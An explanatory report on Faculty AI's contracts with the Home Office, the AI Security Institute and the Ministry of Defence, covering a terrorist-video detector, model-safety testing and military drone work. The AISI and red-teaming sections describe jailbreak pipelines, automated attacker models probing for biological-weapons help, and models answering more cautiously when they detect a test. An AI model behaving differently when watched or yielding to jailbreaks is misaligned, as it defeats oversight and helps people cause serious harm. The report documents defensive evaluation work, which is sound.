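# Faculty AI's contracts with the UK Home Office, the AI Security Institute and the Ministry of Defence

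## The company and its Home Office contracts, from 2014

Faculty is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in London that builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies and advises them on how to use the technology. For the British government, it has built software that detects terrorist videos, tested AI models for the AI Security Institute, which assesses their risks, and worked on AI for military drones. The consulting firm Accenture has owned it since March 2026. Because Faculty sells AI to some parts of government and helps another part judge how dangerous AI is, its contracts raise the question of how far a state can rely on a supplier for independent advice about a technology the supplier also sells.

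Marc Warner, a physicist and former Harvard research fellow, founded the company as Advanced Skills Initiative in 2014 with Angie Ma and Andy Brookes. It began as a fellowship programme that helped people with doctorates move from universities into data science jobs. It then took on client projects under the name ASI Data Science, such as predicting how many bacon sandwiches each easyJet flight should carry. By early 2018, according to Bracknell News, it had worked on more than 200 AI projects, and its clients included easyJet, Tesco and the BBC.

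The company took its present name on 7 February 2019. In its announcement, Faculty (2019) described its business as strategy (advice), software (a platform for building AI models) and skills (training). It also announced that the government, for which it was already building AI, had appointed it to run a review of where departments could make most use of AI. Warner put government work at about a fifth of the business in 2020. Public sector work has grown since, and Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for 'content store'* put the firm's public sector contracts at roughly £45 million over three years. Clients typically own the models Faculty builds for them, but Faculty keeps the right to reuse certain algorithms and software libraries elsewhere.

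### The public bodies and how they buy

The Home Office is the ministry responsible for policing, immigration and counter-terrorism. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sets technology policy and includes the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The Ministry of Defence runs the armed forces, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is its research agency. The National Audit Office examines public spending for Parliament and is independent of ministers and the civil service.

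In a direct award, a public body chooses a supplier without competition. The law allows this only in limited cases, such as extreme urgency or a service that only one firm can provide. DSIT gave "technical reasons" of that kind for a £487,325 award to Faculty in September 2023, which is listed on Find a Tender, the official site for higher-value contracts.

A call-off is a contract that a department places with a firm on a framework agreement, a list of suppliers that a central purchasing body has already approved. The department often holds a short competition among the listed firms first, but sometimes awards the contract without one. A dynamic purchasing system works in much the same way, except that new suppliers can join at any time.

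An award notice is the official public record of a contract award and gives the buyer, supplier, value and dates. The value is often a ceiling or an estimate, so it may not match what the department eventually paid. Notices also appear late. Official guidance asks for publication within 90 days of an award, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) found that departments had met that target for only a quarter of the contracts above £25,000 awarded up to July 2020.

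### Political ties and the disputes of 2020

Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, paid the firm £114,000 for work on the 2016 referendum. Dominic Cummings directed the campaign and became chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in 2019. Cummings's private consultancy, Dynamic Maps, paid the firm nearly £260,000 in 2018 and 2019. The Guardian uncovered the payment, and *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm* (Armitage, 2020) reported it alongside the newspaper group's own £1.3 million investment in Faculty. Warner's brother Ben, who had also worked on the Vote Leave campaign, became an adviser in Downing Street.

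Byline Times (2020) reported that Cummings and Faculty both refused to explain what Dynamic Maps had paid for, though Faculty denied receiving preferential treatment. The company has always said that it won its government contracts through open and proper procurement, and that it gave up political work in 2019. Its only later party link on record is a non-cash donation of £36,000 to the Labour Party in June 2024, listed in *FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED*, Consolidate's profile of the company's donations and contracts.

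The ties became a public dispute when Faculty won contracts for the response to Covid-19. NHSX, then the digital unit of the National Health Service, awarded the largest, worth £2.3 million, for work that included a central store of Covid data. The housing ministry awarded another, worth £400,000, after a competitive round in which no other company bid, according to Paul's *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty*. The business department awarded a third.

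Lord Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister whose responsibilities included supporting procurement across government, held £90,000 of Faculty shares when NHSX placed its contract. Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020) reported that he had declared the holding and relinquished the shares in August 2020. They went into a blind trust, in which the owner gives up control but keeps the financial returns.

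The National Audit Office examined all three contracts as part of a sample of 20 that it had picked for apparent risk. It found that ministers had properly declared their interests where potential conflicts existed, and it found "no evidence of their involvement in procurement decisions or contract management". But according to its report, *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the buyers in two of the three Faculty cases had not documented any consideration of conflicts of interest. NHSX had considered them and concluded that there were none, but its file did not show why it had chosen Faculty, and the public notice appeared five months after the work began.

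The finding on ministers is therefore the best answer the surviving documents allow to the charge of personal interference. It does not show that the buyers handled conflicts of interest properly, and the auditors declined to give that assurance for the emergency contracts as a whole.

A smaller dispute from the same year is closer to the later questions about AISI, because the possible conflict came from Faculty's position inside an advisory body rather than from a minister's shares. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a public body that advised the government on the ethics of data and AI, hired Faculty while a Faculty executive sat on its board. Faculty replied that the executive had stayed out of the decision.

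### The 2018 detector of Islamic State videos

Faculty's Home Office work began with a tool for finding the propaganda of Islamic State, the jihadist group that the British government calls Daesh. In 2017, after deadly attacks at Westminster, at a concert in Manchester and elsewhere in London, the prime minister, Theresa May, called on internet companies to remove extremist propaganda within two hours. The companies replied that human moderators could not cope with the volume and that no automatic system would be accurate enough.

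Faculty's own history of the project, *AI is an operational discipline, not an analytical one*, presents the dispute this way. Tom Drew, who was head of data and innovation in the Home Office's counter-terrorism office and later joined Faculty, consulted a range of experts and then telephoned the firm, which had barely 20 employees. The history does not mention a tender. When the home secretary, Amber Rudd, unveiled the result on 13 February 2018, *UK unveils new technology to fight extremist content online* (Kirka, 2018) reported that the Home Office had provided about £600,000 to develop it.

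The tool is a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories, here Islamic State propaganda and everything else. The developers trained it on more than 1,000 of the group's videos, collected with the help of Home Office staff, academics and security analysts. John Gibson of ASI Data Science told Channel 4, in *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*, that they had deliberately concentrated on official or "quasi-official" releases from the group's media agencies. Homemade videos by individual supporters may therefore have fallen outside the tool's scope.

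ASI Data Science kept the details of how the tool worked secret, but its later history gives an outline. The developers drew signals from both the pictures and the sound of each video. They also transcribed the speech and ran a separate language classifier on the text, which was unusual in 2017. A combined model then weighed all the signals. The tool used only the media file, with no information about who had uploaded it or whom that person knew. The platforms would not share such data, and Drew did not want the tool to depend on it. Processing a video took about as long as playing it, so a platform could check it during upload and stop it before anyone saw it.

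The Home Office meant the tool mainly for small platforms, which could not afford to develop their own. The department's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* gave Vimeo, Telegra.ph and pCloud as examples, and reported that Islamic State supporters had used more than 400 platforms in 2017.

#### What the accuracy figures measure

The department claimed that the tool could detect 94% of Islamic State propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy". The announcement did not explain that the two numbers describe different groups of videos. Ian McLoughlin, a professor of computing at the University of Kent, asked in KirCCS's *Expert comment* (2018) whether the remaining 6% were propaganda videos that the tool had missed or harmless ones that it had flagged.

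Faculty explained both figures in *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022), a case study it wrote for the technology trade association techUK. The 94% is the true positive rate, the share of propaganda videos that the tool flags. The 99.995% is the true negative rate, the share of harmless videos that it correctly leaves alone, so it wrongly flags five in every 100,000. The developers had aimed for that false positive rate because YouTube's engineers had told the Home Office that they would not consider the technology feasible at anything higher.

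Neither number tells a moderator how likely it is that a flagged video really is propaganda. That depends on how much propaganda there is among the uploads:

share of flags that are right = propaganda flagged ÷ (propaganda flagged + harmless videos flagged)

If a platform receives one million videos and 100 of them are propaganda, the tool catches 94 of these and also flags about 50 harmless videos, so 65% of its flags are right. If only ten of the million are propaganda, it catches about nine and still flags about 50 harmless videos, so fewer than one in six flags are right. Half the flags are right when about 53 videos per million are propaganda. The same tool would therefore give more reliable flags on a small site favoured by Islamic State supporters than on a huge general one.

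The share of all videos sorted correctly, which is what "accuracy" usually means, would have been even less informative. If 100 videos in a million were propaganda, a program that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

At the launch, the Home Office stated that only 50 in a million randomly selected videos would need human review. When Channel 4 questioned the figure, the department and ASI Data Science conceded that it was incorrect, because it counted only the videos flagged by mistake. A reviewer has to check every flagged video to find out which ones those are. Faculty nevertheless repeated the error in its 2022 case study, where it gave the number of false alarms, about 250, as the total number of videos that would be flagged for review on a platform with five million uploads a day.

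To estimate the 0.005% false-alarm rate, the developers spent several weeks downloading the first few thousand videos uploaded to the internet each hour. They ran all of them, hundreds of thousands in total, through the model. The Home Office's chief scientific adviser approved the method. It was a sensible way to estimate the burden on a large platform, but the estimate rests on few errors, since 200,000 harmless videos would produce only about ten false alarms at that rate.

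A random sample also consists mostly of videos that nobody would mistake for jihadist propaganda. News reports from Syria, footage from other armed groups and Islamic prayer videos are harder to classify. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, was sceptical of the new tool because he had lost videos from YouTube in 2017 after its AI wrongly labelled them extremist. ASI Data Science had tested its model on difficult examples, but Gibson could not tell Channel 4 whether footage of the Syrian conflict caused more false alarms: "It's possible that that is true, but I don't know that it is true." In a later history, Faculty claimed that the tool could tell propaganda from prayer videos and news coverage, but gave no error rate for either.

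#### Criticism and use

Other critics doubted how much the tool could achieve even if it worked as described. Charlie Winter, who studied extremism at King's College London, called it a positive step but pointed out to Kirka that video made up only a small part of Islamic State's output. Wired reported in the month of the launch that the group could easily evade the detector. Drew has since argued that a model that responds to what propagandists preach is hard to evade, because they would have to change their message. The published test results do not show whether he is right, because the people who made the test videos were not yet trying to evade this tool.

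The Financial Times found in April 2019 that no company had adopted the detector, although companies were its intended users and the government was offering it free. Faculty's later accounts are consistent with this. In the 2022 case study, the firm wrote that law enforcement had been the main user, using the model to find and analyse terrorist material online, and that the firm had extended it to al-Qaeda propaganda in video, audio, images and text. The longer history repeats that the Home Office made the tool free to smaller platforms but names none that installed it.

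Faculty claims that the tool had a larger, indirect effect by proving that automatic detection was possible and so pushing the big platforms to build their own tools. Matt Collins, who led the Home Office's work on preventing radicalisation at the time, recalls in the firm's history that talks with the companies turned from policy to technical detail once officials could show them a working model. That is plausible, and the tool may have sped up the platforms' work. But it cannot have started that work, because the Home Office acknowledged when it announced the tool that many of the major companies had already developed technology of their own.

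### Home Office contracts since 2020

The next Home Office award on record was larger and much less visible. On 22 December 2020 the department gave Faculty a £2 million contract, running from January 2021 to January 2024, to provide "data science and data exploitation" to Innovation Law Enforcement, a Home Office unit. The notice on Contracts Finder (2020), the government's website for contract opportunities and awards, classes the deal as a call-off, which can mean either a short competition or a direct purchase from the supplier list. The notice does not show whether any other firm bid, and its one-line description does not specify what Faculty built. Byline Times (2021) mentioned the contract in an article on Faculty's government work after the referendum, but gave no more detail on its content.

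Faculty's part in a later contract is uncertain. In April 2024 the Home Office awarded a two-year contract to research how "malign actors" try to influence people in Britain and to design responses. BidStats' *Information Operations Research Capability* (2024), a commercial copy of the official notice, lists Faculty, the communications firm Zinc Network and the consultancy Adam Smith International as suppliers. The original notice of 1 May on Contracts Finder (2024) gives a total of £8 million for all three, with no breakdown. Less than three weeks later, the Home Office published another notice on Contracts Finder (2024) for the same work, with the same dates and total, but listing only Adam Smith International.

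The second notice may correct the first, or it may record one supplier's place in a shared arrangement. Until the Home Office clarifies this, it is unclear how much of the £8 million, if any, is Faculty's income. "ASI" in the May notice refers to Adam Smith International, not to Faculty under its former name.

The most recent award is for AI within the Home Office itself. In May 2025 the department announced on Contracts Finder (2025) that it wanted a partner to help create central AI infrastructure. It planned to shortlist suppliers from a dynamic purchasing system for AI and invite only those firms to bid. *Home Office seeks 'AI infrastructure delivery partner'* (Trendall, 2025) describes a central "AI as a Service" that would let staff use AI tools without building or maintaining them, with a particular focus on generative AI. The supplier would work under civil service leadership, from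 defining a problem to live use, and its tasks would include choosing, evaluating and monitoring models. Some of this work resembles the testing that Faculty does for AISI, although its purpose is to get AI into use.

Faculty won the contract, which runs from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2027. The award notice on Contracts Finder (2025) gives conflicting figures for its value. It lists a range of £3 million to £6 million, and the description mentions a maximum of about £3 million for the first year and £6 million in total if the department takes up its options, but the field for the contract's total value shows £600,000.

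The notice does not explain the difference between these figures. The £600,000 could be a first commitment, with the Home Office able to order more work up to the £6 million maximum. It could also be a typing error, since it is exactly a tenth of £6 million. The department updated the notice on 28 November 2025, and Contracts Finder's *Home Office Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure Delivery Partner* (2025), a data file of the same date, still lists £600,000 as the award and £6 million as the maximum. The award is unrelated to the £600,000 that the Home Office spent on the video detector seven years earlier.

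This appears to be the Home Office's latest award to Faculty, though the department may have made later ones that are not yet on the public register.

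## Testing AI models for the government's safety institute, from 2023

In 2023 DSIT began paying Faculty to test AI models that other companies had built. The department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of a new government taskforce on AI that June. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023) that the hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government, which could not match what AI companies paid.

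The taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. In its first progress report, published that day, it argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop tests of dangerous capabilities, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". While recruiting researchers, it also bought in outside expertise. In October it announced contracts with Faculty, the AI testing firm Advai and the American biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023), the contracts concerned how AI could improve human capabilities in specialised fields. By the end of the month the taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

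Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in late October that the taskforce's work would continue in a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute opened in November at an international summit at Bletchley Park, where nine leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. AISI had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May, according to the institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and now has more than 100 technical staff. All of Faculty's known contracts with the institute began before the name change.

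### What testing for misuse involves

*Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) divided AISI's testing into four areas: misuse, effects on society, systems that act with little supervision, and safeguards, which are the measures a developer builds in to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Faculty's contracts mostly concern misuse and safeguards. Misuse testers check whether a model makes it meaningfully easier to cause serious harm, above all with chemical or biological weapons or by hacking. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little to the danger.

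A model may have dangerous knowledge and still refuse to share it, so testers need to examine capability and safeguards separately. OpenAI's (2024) safety report on its o1 model describes both kinds of test. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons questioned a version of o1 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They and later reviewers rated 32 of the 42 conversations low risk and ten medium. The version with safeguards then refused all the prompts rated medium or high.

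Much of this work is red teaming, in which experts act as attackers and look for ways a model could do harm. Clarke (2026), who leads Faculty's work on AI safety and security, distinguishes two forms in *Beyond manual red teaming*. In a single-turn test, the tester puts one question to the model and scores the answer. Such tests are easy to repeat and compare across models, but they can underestimate the danger, partly because models sometimes detect that a question is a test and respond more cautiously. In a multi-turn test, the expert holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to each reply. This is closer to what a real attacker would do, but it is slow. An expert may have as little as ten hours for a whole field, and two experts who start from the same question can get quite different results.

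### The three contracts with AISI

DSIT signed the first contract, the direct award of £487,325 mentioned earlier, on 5 September 2023, two days before the taskforce published its first progress report. Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) describes the work only as having a "link to a unique capability Faculty have". DSIT received one tender and listed price as the only criterion for the award. It did not name the capability, so outsiders cannot check whether other firms lacked it. The claim could be true, since few companies in Britain had worked closely with large language models by then. But the taskforce was signing up other specialist organisations in the same weeks, so the capability must have been narrower than AI safety research in general.

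The second contract was the largest, at £1,054,475, and ran for only three months, from 11 January to 11 April 2024. It was another direct award, and this time DSIT did not give a reason in the notice on Contracts Finder (2024). The description lists four subjects:

- "Multi modal models", which handle images or sound as well as text.
- A "jailbreaking pipeline". A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a pipeline is a series of linked, usually automated steps.
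- "Bio data obfuscation". Obfuscation means disguising or obscuring something, but DSIT did not explain whose data this was or why anyone would disguise it.
- Spear-phishing, the use of fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim.

It is hard to think of one technical reason why only Faculty could have covered all four. Speed seems a likelier motive, but DSIT did not cite urgency in the notice. The agreement at Bletchley Park on testing models before release was only two months old, and AISI was just starting to put it into practice. The notice classes the contract as "works", the category for construction, and dates the award to New Year's Day, so its smaller details may not be reliable.

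The third contract was smaller and more clearly defined. AISI wanted a partner to survey selected closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service because the underlying files are private. According to Contracts Finder (2024), Faculty was to map the models' safeguards, the points where an attacker could reach the models, and the routes an attack might take. AISI's safeguards team would use the results to build threat models, structured accounts of how someone might subvert a system's defences. The notice does not name the models or their developers.

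This contract was worth £298,630 and ran from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. AISI bought the work through a dynamic purchasing system for AI. It apparently invited bids, since it described the work as a "tendered requirement" and suppliers had a deadline of noon on 16 September 2024, a month before the award. The number of bidders is not public. The order form, the AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), lists two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa.

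DSIT published two notices for this contract on 13 November 2024. The earlier one, which Contracts Finder (2024) marks as replaced, gives a possible value of up to £600,000, and the later one raises that to £900,000. Both list the same dates, supplier and £298,630 award. A total for Faculty's AISI work that includes both notices counts this contract twice and comes to about £2.14 million.

The three contracts total £1,840,430, about 84% of which came through direct awards. The second contract was worth about £350,000 a month and the third about £65,000.

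#### Awards to other firms

In January 2024 DSIT made a direct award to Pattern Labs, an American company, for "cyber evaluation, safeguarding analysis and advisory work" at AISI, to start on 1 February (Contracts Finder, 2024). The contract was originally worth £195,434, and in April DSIT extended it and raised its value by half, to £293,151. It is easy to confuse with Faculty's third contract, which has a similar subject and is close to that value.

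No AISI contract with Faculty from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. Faculty did win other kinds of government work in that period, including the Home Office's AI infrastructure contract and a £1.5 million award in August 2025, listed on Contracts Finder (2025), to develop trial AI tools for the "EU reset", the government's effort to improve relations with the European Union. Faculty may still have worked for AISI as another firm's subcontractor, which an award notice would not necessarily show.

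AISI kept buying outside research as its own staff grew. In July 2025 it chose a partner to study AI models' ability to hack and to act on their own. The contract was worth up to £5 million, more than twice the value of all Faculty's AISI contracts together. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids and lists the winner as Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research organisation. The losing bidders' names are not public, so it is unclear whether Faculty was among them. The work differs in subject from Faculty's first contract, but the number of bids suggests that by 2025 AISI had a real choice of suppliers for this kind of research.

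#### What AISI has published

AISI has not published any test results under Faculty's name. In May 2024 it published its first technical results, from tests of publicly available models in April, and reported that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the models' safeguards. Faculty's contract for a jailbreaking pipeline had ended on 11 April. The timing makes it plausible that AISI used Faculty's work in those tests, but AISI did not credit the firm when it announced the results.

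Some of this work should be kept secret, because a detailed survey of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the work DSIT bought for £1.84 million.

### Work for OpenAI

Faculty was a business partner of OpenAI, one of the leading developers, before it worked for the taskforce. On 13 March 2023, almost six months before the first DSIT contract, Faculty (2023) announced that OpenAI had chosen it as its first technical integration partner and the only one in Europe. Faculty would help organisations adapt OpenAI's models to their needs and use them. Its customers for this work already included the health information company WebMD and NHS England, which was using an OpenAI model to create artificial doctors' notes for privacy research. Faculty therefore stood to gain when more organisations adopted OpenAI's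 products, which is relevant to the later argument over its independence.

Faculty also tested models for OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanks Faculty for its "efforts contributing to red teaming" in an endorsement on Faculty's home page. The best documented case is o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024. In its safety report on o1, OpenAI lists Faculty as one of six red-teaming organisations, with Apollo Research, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and Virtue AI.

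The outside testers worked on successive versions of the o1 models from August to mid-September 2024 and from October to early December. Between them they covered hacking, AI research skills, hidden pursuit of the wrong goals, and breaches of OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI described the findings of three of the organisations. One of them, Gray Swan, ran a public contest in which 5% to 6% of attempts to get violent content, self-harm content or malicious code out of o1 succeeded. OpenAI did not attribute any finding to Faculty or specify which subjects Faculty had tested. It did not disclose whether it paid the firm, and it cautioned that taking part was "not an endorsement" of its plans to release the model.

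AISI also tested a version of o1 before release, and OpenAI left those results out of its report. By the last weeks of testing, Faculty was under contract to AISI for the survey of closed models. OpenAI's main models are closed, so they were obvious candidates, but AISI has not disclosed whether the survey included them.

### The AI Safety Fund grant and its results

Faculty's one detailed public result comes from a project that AI developers helped to pay for through the AI Safety Fund. This research fund of more than $10 million was set up in late 2023 by philanthropists and the four founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has managed the fund since the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Faculty as one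 of 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who share over $5 million. Faculty's grant was for automating red teaming for biological risks. The Forum did not publish the size of each grant.

Faculty used the grant to build ARES, the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System, with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. An expert gives the system a topic, and one component writes opening questions about it. A second plays the attacker in a conversation with the model under test. A third scores the conversation for how accurate, detailed and usable the answers are, how readily the model helped and how much harm could follow. The system uses the scores to plan its next round of questions. The expert can read the conversations, starting with the highest scoring, and take over any of them.

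Seven biologists from SecureBio tried ARES on two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, and the order varied so that practice would not favour either method. In the chat window, they held a median of five conversations per session, though some conversations ran to 50 messages. ARES produced 40 conversations per run, and the participants generated hundreds with it across their sessions.

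Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but Clarke reports that not all the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in willingness to help, which rose significantly for both models. Clarke does not give the size of any increase. Scores would probably rise somewhat from volume alone, because a person who sees hundreds of conversations is likely to come across more alarming ones than a person who sees five, even if the automated questions are no better. Clarke accepts that the sample was small and that the test set-up could have affected the scores. The testers also came from the organisation that helped develop the tool.

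The biologists still preferred to work by hand when a line of questioning needed creativity or fine judgement, and they had mixed confidence in the automatic scores. Faculty has not yet established whether ARES works on models with stronger safeguards.

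## Defence work and the January 2025 report on military drones

Faculty moved into defence several years after its first counter-terrorism work. In 2021 it recruited Andrew van der Lem, a former senior official in the business department, to build a defence team. By the time he spoke to Coulter (2025) for *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*, the team had grown to about 70 of Faculty's roughly 400 staff. Public records show little about where the team's income comes from. Only one Ministry of Defence award notice listing Faculty as a supplier has been found. It dates from January 2026 and guarantees the firm no work. Most of the other evidence comes from Faculty, its partners and the press.

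### Experiments for Dstl and the Defence AI Centre

Faculty's earliest documented defence work was as a partner on a contract held by Kainos, a software company from Northern Ireland. Dstl hired Kainos in 2021 to build and test experimental AI for the ministry's new Defence AI Centre. Kainos (2022) put the contract at £7 million and named Faculty and the consultancy Actica as its partners, as did UKAuthority's *Strategy paper sets out AI plans for defence*. The award record in Tussell's *AI and Autonomous Systems Experimentation Hub* gives the value as £7.38 million and lists only Kainos. Faculty's share is not public.

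In a short, undated account, *Demonstrating AI use cases to unlock new opportunities in UK Defence*, Faculty says that its experiments with Dstl for the centre applied AI to problems that other methods had failed to solve. The team looked for objects in satellite images, classified radio signals and used language models to analyse openly available information. It also examined "whether automated behaviour could be programmed onto a UAV" (a drone). Faculty does not describe the behaviour or say whether the attempt succeeded. Van der Lem told Coulter that there were six projects for the centre, including one that saved bandwidth by changing how often satellites sent data to Earth.

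In an endorsement on Faculty's page, Dstl calls the firm "a key part of our Agile Delivery Partner team". Kainos held that title from 2021, so the experiments probably came under its contract. Dstl used the title again for a successor contract in 2023, worth up to £25 million with an option to extend to £45 million. The notice in Stotles' *RM1043.8-1-Defence AI Centre Agile Delivery Partner* does not name the winner, so it gives no basis for attributing that money to Faculty. In December 2025 the ministry awarded £17.5 million of technical support work for the centre, which drew 49 bids according to Find a Tender. Faculty was not among the five winners, which included Advai, the testing firm that had also worked for the Frontier AI Taskforce.

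Dstl appears to have bought at least one other product. Faculty's defence page, *AI for the frontline*, quotes Dstl's praise for a platform called Discovery, which helps analysts with horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. Faculty gives no price or date for it.

### The Hadean partnership

On 27 November 2023 Faculty made a commercial agreement to work with Hadean, a British company that makes simulations for military training and planning. Hadean (2023) announced the agreement without mentioning any government contract or sum of money for the joint work. Hadean would provide simulated environments, which can generate artificial data when there is too little real footage to train or test a model. Faculty would contribute its "experience of developing and deploying AI models onto UAVs and other edge devices". An edge device runs the model on its own hardware, so a drone can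 keep interpreting its camera footage after losing its radio link.

Hadean said Faculty already had that experience, which may have come from the Dstl experiment. Hadean did not specify whether the drones carried weapons or had gone beyond trials. The partners had yet to begin their joint work, which they hoped would produce prototypes for identifying subjects, tracking the movement of objects and exploring autonomous swarms.

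#### Identification, tracking and swarming

A model trained on labelled pictures typically identifies subjects by marking the objects it detects in each frame of video and giving each a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Even if the label is correct, choosing a target still requires judging whether the truck belongs to the enemy, whether the law permits an attack on it, and whether the military gain justifies the likely harm to civilians.

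Identifying an object and proposing it as a target can still overlap. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes Project ANVIL, an Army project with no known link to Faculty, in which soldiers developed models to help drones "find and identify targets". If every category in such a model is a type of enemy equipment, identifying an object comes close to proposing it as a target.

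Tracking connects the detections in one frame with those in the next. The software matches a truck emerging from behind trees to the one it detected a few seconds earlier, and predicts where the truck will go. It can follow an ambulance in the same way as a tank. Tracking therefore involves no decision to attack, although a weapon usually needs a track to hit a moving target.

In a swarm, several drones share a task and coordinate their movements without a separate pilot for each. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) described a trial on Salisbury Plain in England in which soldiers assigned a search area and launched up to six drones at a time. This trial also has no known link to Faculty. Software divided the area among the drones, which scanned for potential targets and sent images to the operator's device, but the software did not carry out an attack.

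Releasing a weapon is a further step, in which a person or a program gives the command to fire, drop or detonate. Some loitering munitions, which circle an area until a target appears, can already perform every step in the sequence. A drone that needs a soldier's approval before it attacks could use the same identification and tracking software as one that does not. The functions listed in Hadean's announcement therefore do not show which kind of drone the partners had in mind.

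### What the Guardian reported

The partnership attracted wide attention only when the Guardian wrote about it on 7 January 2025. Jolly (2025), in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, reported that a company known for its work on AI safety, health and education was also developing AI for military drones. The main evidence was Hadean's announcement from 13 months earlier. The full article, reprinted in Rainbow Radio's *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), described the three functions as work in progress, whereas Hadean had described them as aims. The Guardian did not report that the partnership had produced a working system or that the armed forces had bought one.

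The newspaper understood that Faculty's work with Hadean "did not include weapons targeting", but it did not name a source for this. It also asked whether Faculty was working on drones capable of applying lethal force. According to Rainbow Radio's reprint, Faculty did not answer and declined to give more details of its defence work, citing confidentiality agreements. A spokesperson said only that the company helped defence partners to create "safer, more robust solutions".

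Confidentiality is normal in defence work, and a client agreement could prevent a firm from answering even if the answer were no, so Faculty's silence is not an admission. But the exclusion of targeting covers only the work with Hadean, and Faculty has other defence clients.

Faculty's own marketing also leaves unclear whether the firm works only on identification and tracking or also helps to select targets. On its undated defence page, Faculty offers to automate "elements of the Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage and Assess process". This is a standard military sequence for an attack: detect something, establish its position, follow it, select it as a target and plan the strike, carry out the strike, and check the result. Faculty does not specify which steps it automates.

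There is good evidence that Faculty has put AI models on drones, since Hadean's announcement also quotes van der Lem and Faculty has described its own drone experiment. There is no public evidence that its software has selected a target or released a weapon, but the firm has not ruled out such work.

### The rules on AI in weapons

Faculty told the Guardian that it follows the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines on AI, published in 2022 as *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The five principles are to consider the effects on people, keep humans responsible for what AI systems do, make sure the people involved understand the systems, reduce bias and harm, and make the systems reliable. They do not forbid AI in weapons, so a supplier could follow them and still work on lethal drones. In its latest account of how it applies them, *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report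 2025* (2025), the ministry argued that the case for using AI where it brings clear benefits or more ethical outcomes had "only strengthened" since 2022.

Bidders for the Defence AI Centre contract in 2023 had to show experience of delivering AI in line with ethical principles, either the ministry's or another organisation's. Judging by the weightings in Stotles' copy of the notice, this requirement made up 10% to 20% of the score for essential skills, which helped to decide the shortlist. In the final round, essential skills carried a tenth of the marks for technical competence, so the ethics requirement was worth at most 2% of those marks. The ministry could also consider ethics when it judged the technical proposals, but experience of ethical work could hardly decide the final result by itself.

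Van der Lem told Coulter that Faculty lets employees opt out of defence projects, that "dozens" might do so, and that the firm works only with countries allied to Britain. Neither policy restricts what the software may do.

In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the government to proceed with caution. It called for a treaty or a non-binding international agreement to clarify how the laws of war apply to lethal drones. It also wanted people to keep control of autonomous weapons, which is often described as keeping a human "in the loop". In the strictest sense, the phrase means a person must approve each attack. The government replied that caution was already part of its approach. When the Guardian's article appeared, the Green peer Natalie Bennett complained that ministers had still not fully committed to keeping a human in the loop.

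The government's position in 2026 is still less strict than that. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* quotes the ministry as having "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

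That wording could cover both a soldier who approves every strike and a commander who sets the area, time and permitted types of target in advance, then leaves the machine to act. Such flexibility has a practical use, because a ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile faster than a person could give approval. The policy does exclude weapons with no human involvement at all, so the campaign group Drone Wars UK goes slightly too far in calling it "vague to the point of meaninglessness". But the policy sets no minimum for what the person must know or decide, so it does little to help outsiders judge what a supplier such as Faculty may build.

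### Partnerships with Mistral and Leonardo

Faculty (2024) announced its partnership with Mistral, the leading French developer of language models, on 29 November 2024. It gave financial services and government as examples of where the two firms could work and did not mention the armed forces, but the partnership came to be associated with defence in 2025. Customers can run Mistral's models on their own systems without sending data elsewhere, which would suit a military user with secret information.

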